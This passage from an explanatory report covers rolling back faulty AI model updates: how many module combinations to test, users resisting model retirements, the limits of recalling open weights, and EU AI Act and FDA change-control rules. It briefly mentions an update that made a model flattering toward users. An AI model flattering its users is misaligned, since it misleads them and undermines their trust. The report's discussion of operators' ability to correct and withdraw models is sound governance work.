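versions of the model. If one set of tests takes an hour, testing them all in turn takes nearly 43 days. Adjustable strengths make this hopeless. With five settings for each module, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or almost 10 million.

The operator needs to test modules in combination, because OpenAI found that changes that had looked good individually produced a flattering model together. But it doesn't need to test every combination. A sensible minimum is 12 versions: the one with all ten modules on, the ten with one module off, and the base model. Adding every version with two modules off brings the total to 57. The operator can test these before an incident and restrict emergency withdrawals to the tested versions.

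If the modules arrived one at a time, the operator has probably already tested and used 11 versions: the base model, the base with the first module, the base with the first two, and so on. Three of these are also on the list of 12. Restoring an earlier version from this sequence loses more good updates than removing one module does, but the operator already has a record of how that version performed. The operator could do this first, then test the more selective repair without the pressure of an ongoing fault.

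### When users want the update back

Users may object to a rollback if they have come to like what it removes. The closest evidence comes from the retirement of old models, which also takes away a version people are used to. According to Mint's *End of the road for GPT-4o and GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o but restored access because paying subscribers complained. Some of them preferred its conversational tone. OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of daily users still chose it.

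The same thing happened after OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that some users said newer models were worse at writing or cybersecurity research. These complaints come from people who chose to post online, so they don't show how many users felt this way.

A flattering update is harder to roll back because the users it affects most may also be the ones who most want to keep it. The 2025 rollback began within days, so users had little time to grow attached. After six months, businesses might also have built their own prompts and tests around the faulty version. Keeping both the faulty and restored versions available for a while would ease the change, but this isn't acceptable if the fault is dangerous.

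Users don't always resist. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting in Claude Code because customers asked for it.

An operator can impose a rollback only on models that it runs itself. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone because customers reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. But FLock.io, the company behind this-that-model, has published the weights for anyone to download and run. If it found a fault, it could advise people to set $\lambda$ to zero, but it couldn't change the setting on their machines or make them delete the file. A publisher of open weights has no reliable way to reverse an update after release, so it has much more reason to test the update thoroughly beforehand.

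### Planned changes under EU and US law

Regulators have to decide when a changed system needs a new approval. If every update needed one, weekly updates would be impractical. EU and US law both let a developer describe certain changes in advance so that those changes don't need a new approval.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a new assessment after any substantial modification. But under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

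The Act doesn't require providers to keep old weights or return to them. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system in breach must bring it back into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A rollback could restore compliance. Article 15 also mentions backup plans as a possible way to make a system robust. Because a rollback changes the system, a provider would be wise to include it in the documents for the first assessment, along with the tests the restored version must pass.

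Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

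Section 515C doesn't prescribe a rollback either, but it lets the FDA authorize a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes, so the original version should be acceptable to return to. The agency can also require the plan to identify whom the manufacturer must notify if the device doesn't work as intended. A manufacturer that wants to return to the third of five updates, or remove only the second, has reason to describe that in the plan too, because the FDA's judgement about the original device doesn't cover those versions.
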